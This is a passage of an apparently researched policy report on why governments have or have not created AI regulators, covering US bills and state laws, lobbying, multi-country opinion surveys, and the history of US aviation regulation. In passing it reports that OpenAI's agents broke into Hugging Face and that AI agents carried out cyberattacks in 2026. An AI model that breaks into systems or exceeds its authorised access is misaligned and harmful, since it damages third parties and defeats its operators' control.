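| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | New Under Secretary in the Commerce Department; relies on licensed auditors | Rules for safety plans; temporary orders to suspend a model; fines of up to $10 million per violation per day | With two House committees |
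| FRONTIER Act rewrite, November 2026 | Keeps audits and extends them to self-improving AI | Wider incident reporting; stricter state laws survive | Summary only |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer), November 2026 | Outside checks; no body named in the announcement | Civil penalties; emergency power to stop a model | Outline only |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | New cabinet-level department | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until the regulator has rules and a review process | Introduced in both chambers |
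| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), September 2025 | Testing programme in the Energy Department | Mandatory tests; fines of at least $1 million a day | With a Senate committee |
| National AI Charter Act, October 2026 | New National AI Charter Authority | Charters for companies; approval of high-risk systems before release | Framework, not yet a bill |

None of them had become law by early December 2026. Legislators, like voters, are also divided over who should have the power. Some proposals would give it to the Commerce or Energy department. Representative Ted Lieu's planned "kill switch" bill would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown, and Senator Mark Warner's framework, which includes a different SAFE AI Act, would put a federal standards agency in charge of testing.

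### What the states have built

The states have moved faster than Congress, but they too have mostly assigned AI oversight to existing bodies. California came close to creating a new one in 2024. An early version of a safety bill, SB 1047, would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government. Legislators cut the division that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill in September.

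SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general can sue firms that break the law. California therefore has a frontier AI law but no AI regulator to administer it. The emergency shutdown power that his expert panel recommended in autumn 2026 would go well beyond SB 53.

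New York comes closest to a dedicated body. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets up an office to oversee large developers, but places it inside the Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, while Connecticut's narrower law concentrates on internal reporting and whistleblowers.

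CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did became law. Utah's HB 286 failed even though its requirements were modest. The bill, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to an existing state office. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the Senate let it die, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia went on to beat a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. One primary is weak evidence of voters' views on AI, since they had other reasons to choose between the two men, but sponsoring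 the bill evidently did not stop Fiefia from winning.

### Why support has not become a statute

Congress divides its work by subject, and AI cuts across those subjects. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill. Its drafters split it up so that each part would need only one committee. This worked for the research and technology parts, which soon cleared the Science Committee, but the safety rules went to Energy and Commerce, with Science sharing jurisdiction.

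Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a committee vote in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September Obernolte was hoping only for a hearing in November. On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 lapses.

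A select committee could get round the problem, so it matters a great deal that incoming chairs lobbied against one. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said whether he wants one. A new agency would make the rivalry between committees worse, because the committee overseeing it would gain hearings and influence over its budget at the expense of the others.

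Pre-emption of state AI laws has been a condition of a deal, because it is what AI firms most want from Congress. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

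Safety advocates see the bargain differently because the state laws are the country's only binding rules written for frontier models. A weak federal law that replaced them could leave the public with less protection than it has now. Bullock called the June draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged that it would do more harm than good, because it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the FRONTIER Act targeted as introduced. That version would have removed much of the work of New York's new office before it opened.

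Many conservatives dislike pre-emption too. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. The sponsors have no obvious solution, because overriding more state laws loses them votes among safety advocates and defenders of states' rights, while overriding fewer, as in Trahan's November rewrite, gives the industry less for its support.

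Divided government only partly explains why Congress did not create an AI regulator. It was an obstacle in 2023 and 2024, when Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate and the presidency. From January 2025 Republicans controlled all three, and most Republican voters favoured an agency, but Congress still did not create one. The president opposed binding rules, and his party had little reason to defy him over an issue that almost nobody named as the country's most important problem.

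The industry has also put money into elections. In August 2025 a group of political action committees called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigns for national rules in place of state ones, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. The effect of this spending is unclear.

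Firms' influence on the text of bills is easier to see. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the week Altman met congressional leaders. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder. Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that sounded tougher. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it included government authority to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a firm could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

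Opponents of regulation also invoke China. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, has warned against regulating "ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Her objection is to having fifty sets of rules, and a single federal regulator would address it. A stronger argument is that any binding rule slows American firms while Chinese firms carry on. Amodei partly accepts this argument. He rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, but he wants development to slow down. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, sees the rivalry as a reason to cooperate, and plans a bill to let American laboratories work with Chinese ones on shared safety tests.

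Fear of China also leads to regulation of chips. In November the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, and in early December two congressional panels questioned Nvidia's chief executive. Members of both parties will vote to restrict a large American technology company to keep technology from China. Supporters of an AI safety regulator cannot appeal to the same fear unless they can argue that unsafe laboratories are easy to steal from.

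### Whether AI needs its own agency

Some people who want AI regulated still oppose a new agency. Their simplest argument is that existing agencies already know the fields where AI does harm. The FDA understands medical devices, and bank regulators understand lending. A new agency, they say, would duplicate this work and get into disputes with existing agencies over jurisdiction.

That argument works well for AI products in a particular field, but less well for a general model that could help someone attack a power grid, because no single agency covers the risk. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, doubts that existing agencies have the expertise or coordination to oversee AI (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Anthropic episode supports his view. The Commerce Department had to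 use a power meant for exports, could not satisfy legislators about its legal basis and withdrew the controls within weeks. A defender of existing agencies could reply that the department needed a clearer power, which the FRONTIER Act would supply without a new agency.

The other recurring objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. An AI agency would oversee a handful of very rich companies and would have to hire from them, since few other people understand the technology. Even Blumenthal, who favoured a new body, raised this concern at the 2023 hearing, warning that the companies would outmanoeuvre an agency that lacked scientific expertise.

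But private auditors have the same weakness, and it may be worse if the firms choose and pay them. Fiefia said Utah's legislators were trying to work out how to prevent this conflict of interest. The FRONTIER Act addresses it by requiring government licences for auditors and an annual report to Congress on their independence from the industry. If the government has to police the auditors closely enough to trust them, it needs much of the expertise that the auditors were supposed to make unnecessary.

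A new agency would also need time to find staff and write rules, and AI may have changed by then. Fiefia, arguing against a three-year freeze on state laws, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and the same could be said of an agency's first three years. But auditors would take time too. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that there is no private market for this kind of assurance yet, so the government must do the checking itself at first and hand it over gradually. The delay is a good reason to give the Commerce Department emergency powers at once, but it isn't a reason to avoid founding an agency that would take them over later.

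### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, and in the exit poll described earlier a majority of voters said AI and data centres heavily influenced their vote. If public opinion leads to regulators through elections, the effect should start to show from January 2027.

Some effects came sooner, including a new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members from both parties. Several newcomers to Congress campaigned on AI or have plans for it, according to Crowell & Moring. Abdul El-Sayed, senator-elect for Michigan, proposes an independent AI safety agency. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, wants federal rules with independently verified standards and fines. William Lawrence of Michigan built his campaign on opposition to a local data centre. Of the three, only El-Sayed is described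 as wanting a new agency.

Lawmakers moved fastest on data centres, at a time when voters were angry about electricity bills. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, direct the existing energy regulator to protect households from the cost of powering data centres. Senators had introduced the bill in September, so the election cannot fully explain the vote. The 73 votes exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and no AI safety bill has had comparable support.

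Wiblin thinks Congress can do a good deal without overriding Trump, such as adding money for CAISI to the spending and defence bills that a president can hardly veto, and questioning company staff under oath. Either would help, but neither would give CAISI power over firms. He thinks the attacks on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned of catastrophe as he left, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. If he is right, the majorities in the polls, which long predated both events, were not enough to make legislators act without a shock.

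The few forecasts of a federal law are cautious. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months. Butler did not expect a bill to be signed in that time, and Matt Schruers, who heads the computer industry's trade association, expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive. Three panellists with positions to defend are a small sample, but the industry representative and the privacy campaigner agreed. A comprehensive law that also creates a dedicated regulator would be harder to pass, so the odds of one within the year must be lower still. Wiblin guesses that Trump would change his mind, or Congress would have enough votes to override him, only after another demonstration of what AI can do that is at least as shocking as the last. He advises people to draft the legislation before then.

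## Support for an AI authority and what governments created, country by country

The United States has majority support for an AI agency but has not created one. One country cannot show whether public support makes a difference. Several other governments have faced the same choice since 2021, and some passed binding AI laws. Two surveys used the same questions in many countries, so it is possible to check whether governments did more where more people wanted a regulator.

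### One question in eleven countries

Researchers at universities in Turin, Copenhagen and Sussex and at a South Korean research institute surveyed 24,493 people for SCOaPP-11 (Societal Challenges, Public Opinion and Public Policies). The survey covered the United States, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland and Sweden. In every country, a majority supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, the researchers reported in the online magazine Social Europe (2026). Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

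The researchers were not campaigning for AI regulation. According to Copenhagen Business School's *Grand challenges and public opinion*, an earlier version of the survey covered ageing, automation, climate policy and war in ten countries, and was funded by universities and research bodies. The fieldwork dates are unclear because the magazine article gives both spring 2024 and 2024 to 2025. Some of the team presented results from ten countries in May 2024, so they may have added the eleventh later. Either way, people answered well before the cyberattacks by AI agents in 2026.

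People who support "an independent authority" want different things. Respondents also chose the level at which AI should be governed, with options ranging from single-sector bodies to global institutions. About as many chose the national level as chose something beyond it, and the latter group was divided between organisations such as the EU and global ones such as the United Nations. The four in five who support an authority may therefore include Britons who want the UN to govern AI rather than a new regulator in London.

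Italy and South Korea seem to have reached 60% for different reasons. Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, surveyed 25 countries and found that Italians were among the people most concerned about AI and South Koreans were the least concerned. Only around four in ten Italians trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with around seven in ten Germans. Many Italians may fear AI but doubt that an authority would help, whereas many South Koreans may see less to fear. GovAI's review of earlier surveys, *What does the public think about AI*, describes the Italian combination as common, with people supporting regulation in general but having only low to middling trust in the governments and companies that would carry it out. Still, people in the Pew survey tended to trust their own country to regulate AI more than they trusted the EU, China or the United States,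 as Combs (2025) reported in *AI anxiety*.

Part of the demand for regulation comes from worry about jobs. SCOaPP-11 asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers. Support for strict rules was highest when the firm gained no extra profit from the job losses and lowest when new jobs were also created. Britons and Americans were among the strongest supporters of strict rules, while South Koreans, Danes and Norwegians supported them less. The paper suggests that generous unemployment insurance may make people less worried about AI replacing workers, which would fit Denmark and Norway. A regulator that tested models for dangerous capabilities would not address these worries.

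### An experiment on kinds of regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to measure what people would give up to get a proposal, which a question about that proposal alone cannot show. In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people pairs of invented options whose features vary at random, then estimate from their choices how much each feature matters. The two Swedish political scientists surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

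Each proposal for regulating AI aimed to strengthen either people's safety or innovation, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Every respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in work, policing and war. For each pair, they chose the proposal they preferred and then rated both from 1 to 7.

A respondent who prefers a government's safety proposal to a firm's innovation proposal may care about safety or about who wrote the proposal, and it is impossible to tell which from that one answer. But a computer assigned the features at random, so safety proposals came from governments about as often as from firms, and the effect of who wrote them evens out over thousands of choices. If people didn't care about safety, they would choose the safety proposal half the time.

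Safety proposals won about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, roughly 56% to 44%. This gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so that aim both won and lost. The gap implies that safety won about 60% of the pairs in which the aims differed.

When people weighed safety and public authority separately, their preference for governments over firms was only about a quarter as large as their preference for safety. That implies a government proposal would beat a firm's by roughly 53 to 47, a narrower margin than one would guess from polls in which three quarters or more of Americans want a federal agency. Being listed first mattered more, since the first proposal on the page won 56% of all contests. The computer shuffled the features across the two positions, so this effect does not distort the other results.

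| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety, less strongly | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | 5.59 | Safety, but the difference could be chance | Government, more than anywhere else | National |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
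| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

When asked whether AI requires regulation, people in every country gave an average answer above the neutral 4. Countries differed when people had to choose between kinds of rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to rules written by firms because people turn to private bodies where the state is less able to govern a complex technology. Their breakdown by subject supports a more limited explanation, since Brazilians and South Africans leaned towards firms on AI in the workplace, where firms are the ones using it, but not on policing or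 war. People in the two leading AI powers were the least willing to accept international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade, in which opinion follows a country's competitive position.

The results from India and China warrant some caution. Few Indians with little education took part, so the weighting counted some of those who did as heavily as 17 average respondents, and only 47% of the Indian sample passed an attention check. Chinese respondents gave high ratings to every proposal, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute mostly to how they tend to answer surveys. People in an autocracy may also be wary of criticizing their government to a survey company.

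Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach is the least consistent with what citizens want, including American citizens, and that the EU's comes closest. Their conclusion is persuasive on safety and innovation but weaker on institutions, because the experiment varied who would develop the rules and never mentioned who would enforce them. Someone who preferred government rules could have been thinking of a new agency, an existing ministry or a list of banned uses enforced by the courts.

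The experiment also compared ordinary respondents with an elite of 1,632 people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, the background most legislators and senior officials come from. The elite's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker than that of people with none of these advantages, but its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. If decision-makers think like this elite, they are less worried about AI than their voters but more comfortable with a public regulator, so the difference in opinion does not explain why so few regulators exist.

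In SCOaPP-11, ideology was the strongest personal predictor of opinions on regulation, with the left favouring stricter rules, while Lundgren and Tallberg found that ideology hardly mattered but people's sense of AI's risks did. The most likely reason for the difference is that SCOaPP-11 asked about rules to protect jobs, which left and right have long disagreed about. A regulator focused on dangerous models might therefore attract support from both sides, at least until it began to deal with employment.

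### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and is the most extensive binding AI law in any of these places. It bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for uses it treats as high-risk, such as recruitment, with separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rules on particular uses. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the developers' duties through its AI Office.

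The powers over those developers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission clearly meets two of the four tests for a dedicated regulator, because it can demand information and can stop or fine developers.

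The office does less well on the other two. The Commission set it up by its own decision in January 2024, a few months before the act became law, and the act defines it as a function of the Commission. It has more than a hundred staff, but it is not a separate legal entity, and its money comes through the Commission's budget. A future Commission could merge or rename the office but could not drop its duties without a change in the law. The office still has stronger statutory powers than any other institution in this comparison that works only on AI.

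Public opinion does not explain the office's powers well. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made AI a common subject for pollsters. In November 2023, when negotiators were settling the rules for general-purpose models, the governments of France, Germany and Italy jointly argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. SCOaPP-11 later found majorities for an independent authority in all three countries. The European Parliament wanted binding duties, and the final text contains them. Voters may have had some influence through the Parliament, whose members are elected, but three of the EU's largest governments argued against what majorities of their own citizens seem to have wanted.

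Public opinion also did not protect the law from later changes. In early 2025, leaders at an AI summit in Paris turned away from regulation and towards investment. YouGov's *European Political Monthly* survey found that between 55% and 73% of people in each of seven EU countries still considered effective regulation more important than encouraging development. The EU amended the act anyway. The changes, which took effect in July 2026, simplified it and postponed several of the duties for high-risk uses, as the SCOaPP-11 researchers noted in Social Europe. The act's powers over general-purpose models remained in place.

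### National bodies inside the EU

Every member state must name authorities to enforce the AI Act, but can choose whether to create a new one. Spain created AESIA, a supervisory agency for AI. Its parliament authorised the agency in the 2022 budget law, passed in December 2021. The cabinet approved the agency's founding rules in August 2023, and the agency opened in A Coruña. AESIA is a separate legal entity with its own staff and budget, but it answers to the ministry for digital affairs. It can inspect firms under the act, and in March 2025 the cabinet approved a draft law setting out the penalties. Of all the bodies here, AESIA comes closest to passing the four tests.

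Spanish legislators authorised AESIA, the country's AI supervision agency, eight months after the Commission proposed the AI Act and almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. Spain had no popular movement for an AI regulator at the time. The government expected EU law to require a supervisor soon and wanted to set one up early. It also wanted to move public agencies out of Madrid, and several cities competed to host this one. Voters who support an AI regulator began considering the question after legislators had authorised the agency.

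Italy's AI law of September 2025 divides oversight between two existing agencies, the one that promotes digital public services and the one for national cybersecurity. Both are close to the government, so it is doubtful that they amount to the independent authority that 60% of Italians supported. Italy's data protection authority, which is independent, had told parliament in 2024 that it was suited to the task. Denmark also chose an existing agency, the one for digital government, and Germany chose the regulator of its electricity and telecommunications networks. Poland's government drafted a law to create a new commission.

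These differences should help show whether public support leads to new agencies, since the legal duty was the same everywhere and only the choice of body varied. But the clearest case of a new agency predates the polls, which makes it hard to credit public support. Germans trust the EU's regulation of AI more than people in almost any other European country, yet they got no new agency. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023 and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people considered the EU's planned rules adequate.

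Norway is in SCOaPP-11 but not in the EU, though it follows much of the EU's market law through a treaty. Its government has been preparing to adopt the AI Act and chose the existing communications authority to coordinate supervision.

### South Korea and China

Support for an AI authority in South Korea was among the lowest, and the country was one of the first to pass a general AI law. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, during a constitutional crisis over the president's declaration of martial law, and the act took effect in January 2026. Members had merged 19 bills into it, so the work was well under way before the crisis.

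The act requires firms to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and sets further duties for uses with a high impact on people's lives and for the most powerful models. The science ministry can investigate firms and order them to correct violations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. The act also gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis, but the institute does research and testing and has no power over firms.

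South Korea therefore passes the tests on statute and information and barely passes the one on fines, but the act gives the power to a ministry with many other tasks. One of those tasks is to promote the AI industry, which is also the first purpose in the act's full title. South Koreans who supported an independent authority got much of the content they wanted in the law, but the regulator has little independence.

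China has no single AI regulator either, but its government has more control over AI products than any other in this comparison. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, shares responsibility for generative AI with several ministries under rules that took effect in August 2023. Before launching a public service that could influence opinion, a firm must pass a security assessment and register. Officials can order changes to the service or suspend it. The rules cover political content as well as safety. Chinese respondents to Lundgren and Tallberg's survey preferred government rules to firms' rules and national rules to international ones, which is what they have. But China has no elections through which voters could have enforced these preferences, so the match between policy and opinion there cannot be evidence that voters shape policy.

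### The United Kingdom

Pollsters have measured support for an AI regulator more often and more carefully in Britain than in most countries, and they have found very high support. In November 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed more than 3,500 people. According to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*, nearly nine in ten said it was important that the government or regulators could halt AI products that posed a risk of serious harm, and over 75% wanted the government or independent regulators, rather than companies alone, to oversee AI safety. The sample came from a panel recruited at random, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, so the results cannot be explained by opt-in recruitment, a weakness of most American polls on AI.

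A year later, an Ada Lovelace Institute poll found that 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. The institute wants AI regulated, which may have influenced the question's wording. However, SCOaPP-11, which had no such sponsor, had already found more than 80% support with a broader question.

Britain also has the clearest record of a political promise. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election committed the party to binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). Labour won a large majority in the House of Commons, enough to pass almost any law, but no bill followed. In December 2025 the technology minister effectively ruled out a general AI bill for the foreseeable future, and the Ada Lovelace Institute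 published its poll the next day (Hersey, 2025, *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*).

Britain has none of the usual American obstacles, such as a filibuster, a presidential veto or state laws that a national law would override, and the governing party, Labour, had made a written commitment. But the government had no reason to fear the voters if it broke the promise, because AI was one item in a long manifesto and hardly anyone had chosen Labour because of it. In 2026, a cyberattack on a government department and a warning from the government's own experts changed the politics, but they led only to a Cabinet committee.

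The British government met one public demand that placed little burden on companies, the testing of powerful AI. Before the world's first AI safety summit in 2023, a British government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, commissioned a poll in nine countries on whether independent experts should do such testing. Agreement was highest in Britain and Singapore, at 76%, and lowest in Japan, at 59%. Britain then launched its AI Safety Institute to test powerful AI. The poll probably didn't prompt the decision, because the government had been building a team for this since the summer.

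In Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, 78% of respondents wanted the AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, or a similar body to have real powers to make AI systems safe. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults for it in December 2025. The *UK AI Compass* deliberately included extra voters from constituencies that parties had won or lost by less than three points, the voters a government most wants to please. The results did not sway ministers in the months that followed.

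### Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada are not in SCOaPP-11, but surveys there had similar results. In early 2024, a large majority of Australians surveyed by University of Queensland researchers supported a new government body to regulate AI. In an August 2025 Leger poll, more than eight in ten Canadians thought governments should regulate AI. Majorities in both countries also told Pew they trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, though neither country is a member.

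Australia's government came quite close to proposing an AI regulator. In September 2024 it consulted the public on ten mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI and three ways to enact them, one of which was a general AI act with its own regulator. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, urged ministers to put the mandatory safeguards on hold while they looked for gaps in existing law. That December, the government's National AI Plan dropped the separate act and relied on existing laws and regulators. It also promised about A$30 million for an AI safety institute, which would advise regulators but could not give firms orders.

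Polls showed that a large majority of Australians supported an AI regulator, but ministers followed their own advisers, who opposed one. Expert commissions often appear in accounts of how regulators begin, but here a group of experts helped to stop one. Economists who are asked about productivity are likely to count the cost of new rules.

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have let a minister order firms to hand over records, have their systems audited, and stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. It provided for an AI and Data Commissioner to help enforce the law, but the commissioner would have been an official in the minister's own department, which also promotes Canadian industry. Critics objected to this arrangement and to the lack of consultation beforehand. A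 committee of MPs was still working on the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025 as he prepared to resign, and all unfinished bills lapsed. The AI minister in the next government said the act would not return in its old form.

The Canadian plan ran out of time in Parliament after two and a half years. It attracted few defenders, though Parliament never voted it down. In November 2024, while the bill was stalled, the government launched an AI safety institute, which did not require a new law.

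### Support and institutions side by side

| Who decided | Support | What exists | That body's powers over AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Majorities for an independent authority in all seven member states surveyed, from around 60% in Italy | AI Office inside the Commission; national authorities | Can demand information, evaluate and withdraw models, and fine |
| Norway | Majority for an independent authority | Existing communications authority, chosen to coordinate | Depend on the adoption of the EU's act |
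| South Korea | Around 60% for an independent authority | Science ministry; AI safety institute | Ministry can investigate, order corrections and impose small fines |
| United Kingdom | More than 80% for an independent authority | AI Security Institute | None |
| United States | Majority for an independent authority; 55% to 80% for an agency in national polls | CAISI | None of its own |
| China | No comparable question; 5.59 out of 7 that AI requires regulation | Internet regulator and several ministries | Can review services before launch, and suspend them |
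| Australia | Large majority for a new body | AI safety institute | None |
| Canada | More than 80% for government regulation | AI safety institute | None |

The eleven countries in SCOaPP-11 represent only about five separate decisions. Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden are all in the EU and under the same AI Act, so they count as one. The other four are Norway, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The total may be closer to four, because Norway is following the EU.

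The share of cases with both majority support and a binding AI law depends on whether countries or decisions are counted. Eight of the eleven countries (73%), the seven EU members and South Korea, had a majority in favour and now have a binding national or European AI law. If the EU counts as one decision, the figure is two out of five (40%), with Norway's law still in progress. None of the five has produced a dedicated regulator that passes all four tests, because the strongest powers belong to the European Commission and a South Korean ministry.

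Among these five decisions, greater public support did not go with stronger institutions. Britons were the most enthusiastic, but their government created a body with no powers over firms, while South Korea's legislature passed a binding law although its public was among the least enthusiastic. This does not show that support makes strong institutions less likely. Three of the five countries, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no binding law of this kind yet, so even if support were unrelated to the outcome, there would be a 60% chance that the most enthusiastic country would be one of them.

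Adding more countries like these would not help much, because every country in SCOaPP-11 had a majority in favour of an AI authority, as did Australia, and nobody seems to have found a country where most people oppose one. These surveys can therefore test only whether a larger majority has more effect than a smaller one. Politicians may see little difference between 60% and 80% support if few voters in either case would change their vote over the issue.

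The laws may also have affected the answers. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, around the time SCOaPP-11 was in the field, so some Europeans may have heard that rules were coming and felt less need for an authority. Britons and Americans had no such reassurance. Another survey, described in Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, found in 2026 that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, against 35% in continental Europe. People may worry more where nobody is in charge of the problem, or those in English-speaking countries may hear more about AI and its dangers. Neither survey provides a way to separate the two explanations.

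The differences between countries fit the timing of their legislation better than their levels of public support. The EU and South Korea had both passed their laws by the end of 2024. The British, Australian and Canadian governments were still drafting, consulting or waiting for a committee when governments' enthusiasm shifted to investment in early 2025, and within a year all three had dropped or shelved their plans. Public opinion had not shifted in the same way. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports an April 2025 survey in six countries, including Brazil, Japan and the United States, in which people were far less enthusiastic about deregulation than their governments.

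Five or eight cases are too few to prove that timing was decisive, and Canada complicates that explanation because its government introduced a bill two years before the EU finished its own, yet did not pass it in time. Still, the EU kept its law after 2025, in a weaker form, while opinion was no less favourable in the countries that had only plans. Repealing a law takes a majority of legislators, whereas ministers can abandon a plan by doing nothing, leaving its supporters to find the votes.

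## The Federal Aviation Agency, 1958

Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in August 1958, three months after the second of two collisions between airliners and military jets. Public fear does not fully explain the agency's creation. The federal government had already been regulating flying for 32 years, often at the industry's own request, and an adviser to President Eisenhower had proposed an independent agency in May 1957, about a year before the collisions.

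### Two earlier laws

President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926 at the urging of aviation leaders, who thought the aeroplane would never reach its commercial potential without federal action, according to the FAA (2012). Some opponents distrusted government interference, and others wanted to leave regulation to the states. A board Coolidge appointed to study the question favoured federal safety rules, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The Commerce Department then began to license pilots, certify aircraft, make safety rules and investigate accidents. It also had a duty to foster air commerce, so federal aviation regulation began with a dual mandate. A branch of the department did this work, rather than a dedicated regulator.

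On 6 May 1935 an airliner crashed near Atlanta, Missouri, killing five of the eight people aboard, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Air Commerce blamed the Weather Bureau, the pilot and the airline's ground staff. In June 1936 a Senate committee under Royal Copeland instead blamed faulty navigation aids, which were the Bureau of Air Commerce's responsibility. According to TIME's *Transport*, one of the committee's investigators testified that the bureau had "economized to a hazardous extent". Five more major crashes followed in a single December and January.

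The FAA's chronology, in an entry reposted by aiREFORM, says the Cutting controversy gave impetus to the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938. The law still took three years to pass, and the airlines had their own reasons to want it. It covered entry to the industry, routes and fares as well as safety, according to EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*, and control of entry protects established airlines from new rivals.

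The 1938 act created an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority, which lasted two years. President Roosevelt split it in 1940, and the statute didn't protect it because Congress had temporarily given him the power to reorganise agencies. A Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) wrote the safety rules, investigated accidents and regulated routes and fares. A Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), back inside the Commerce Department, ran air traffic control, licensed pilots and enforced the board's rules.

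### An overloaded system

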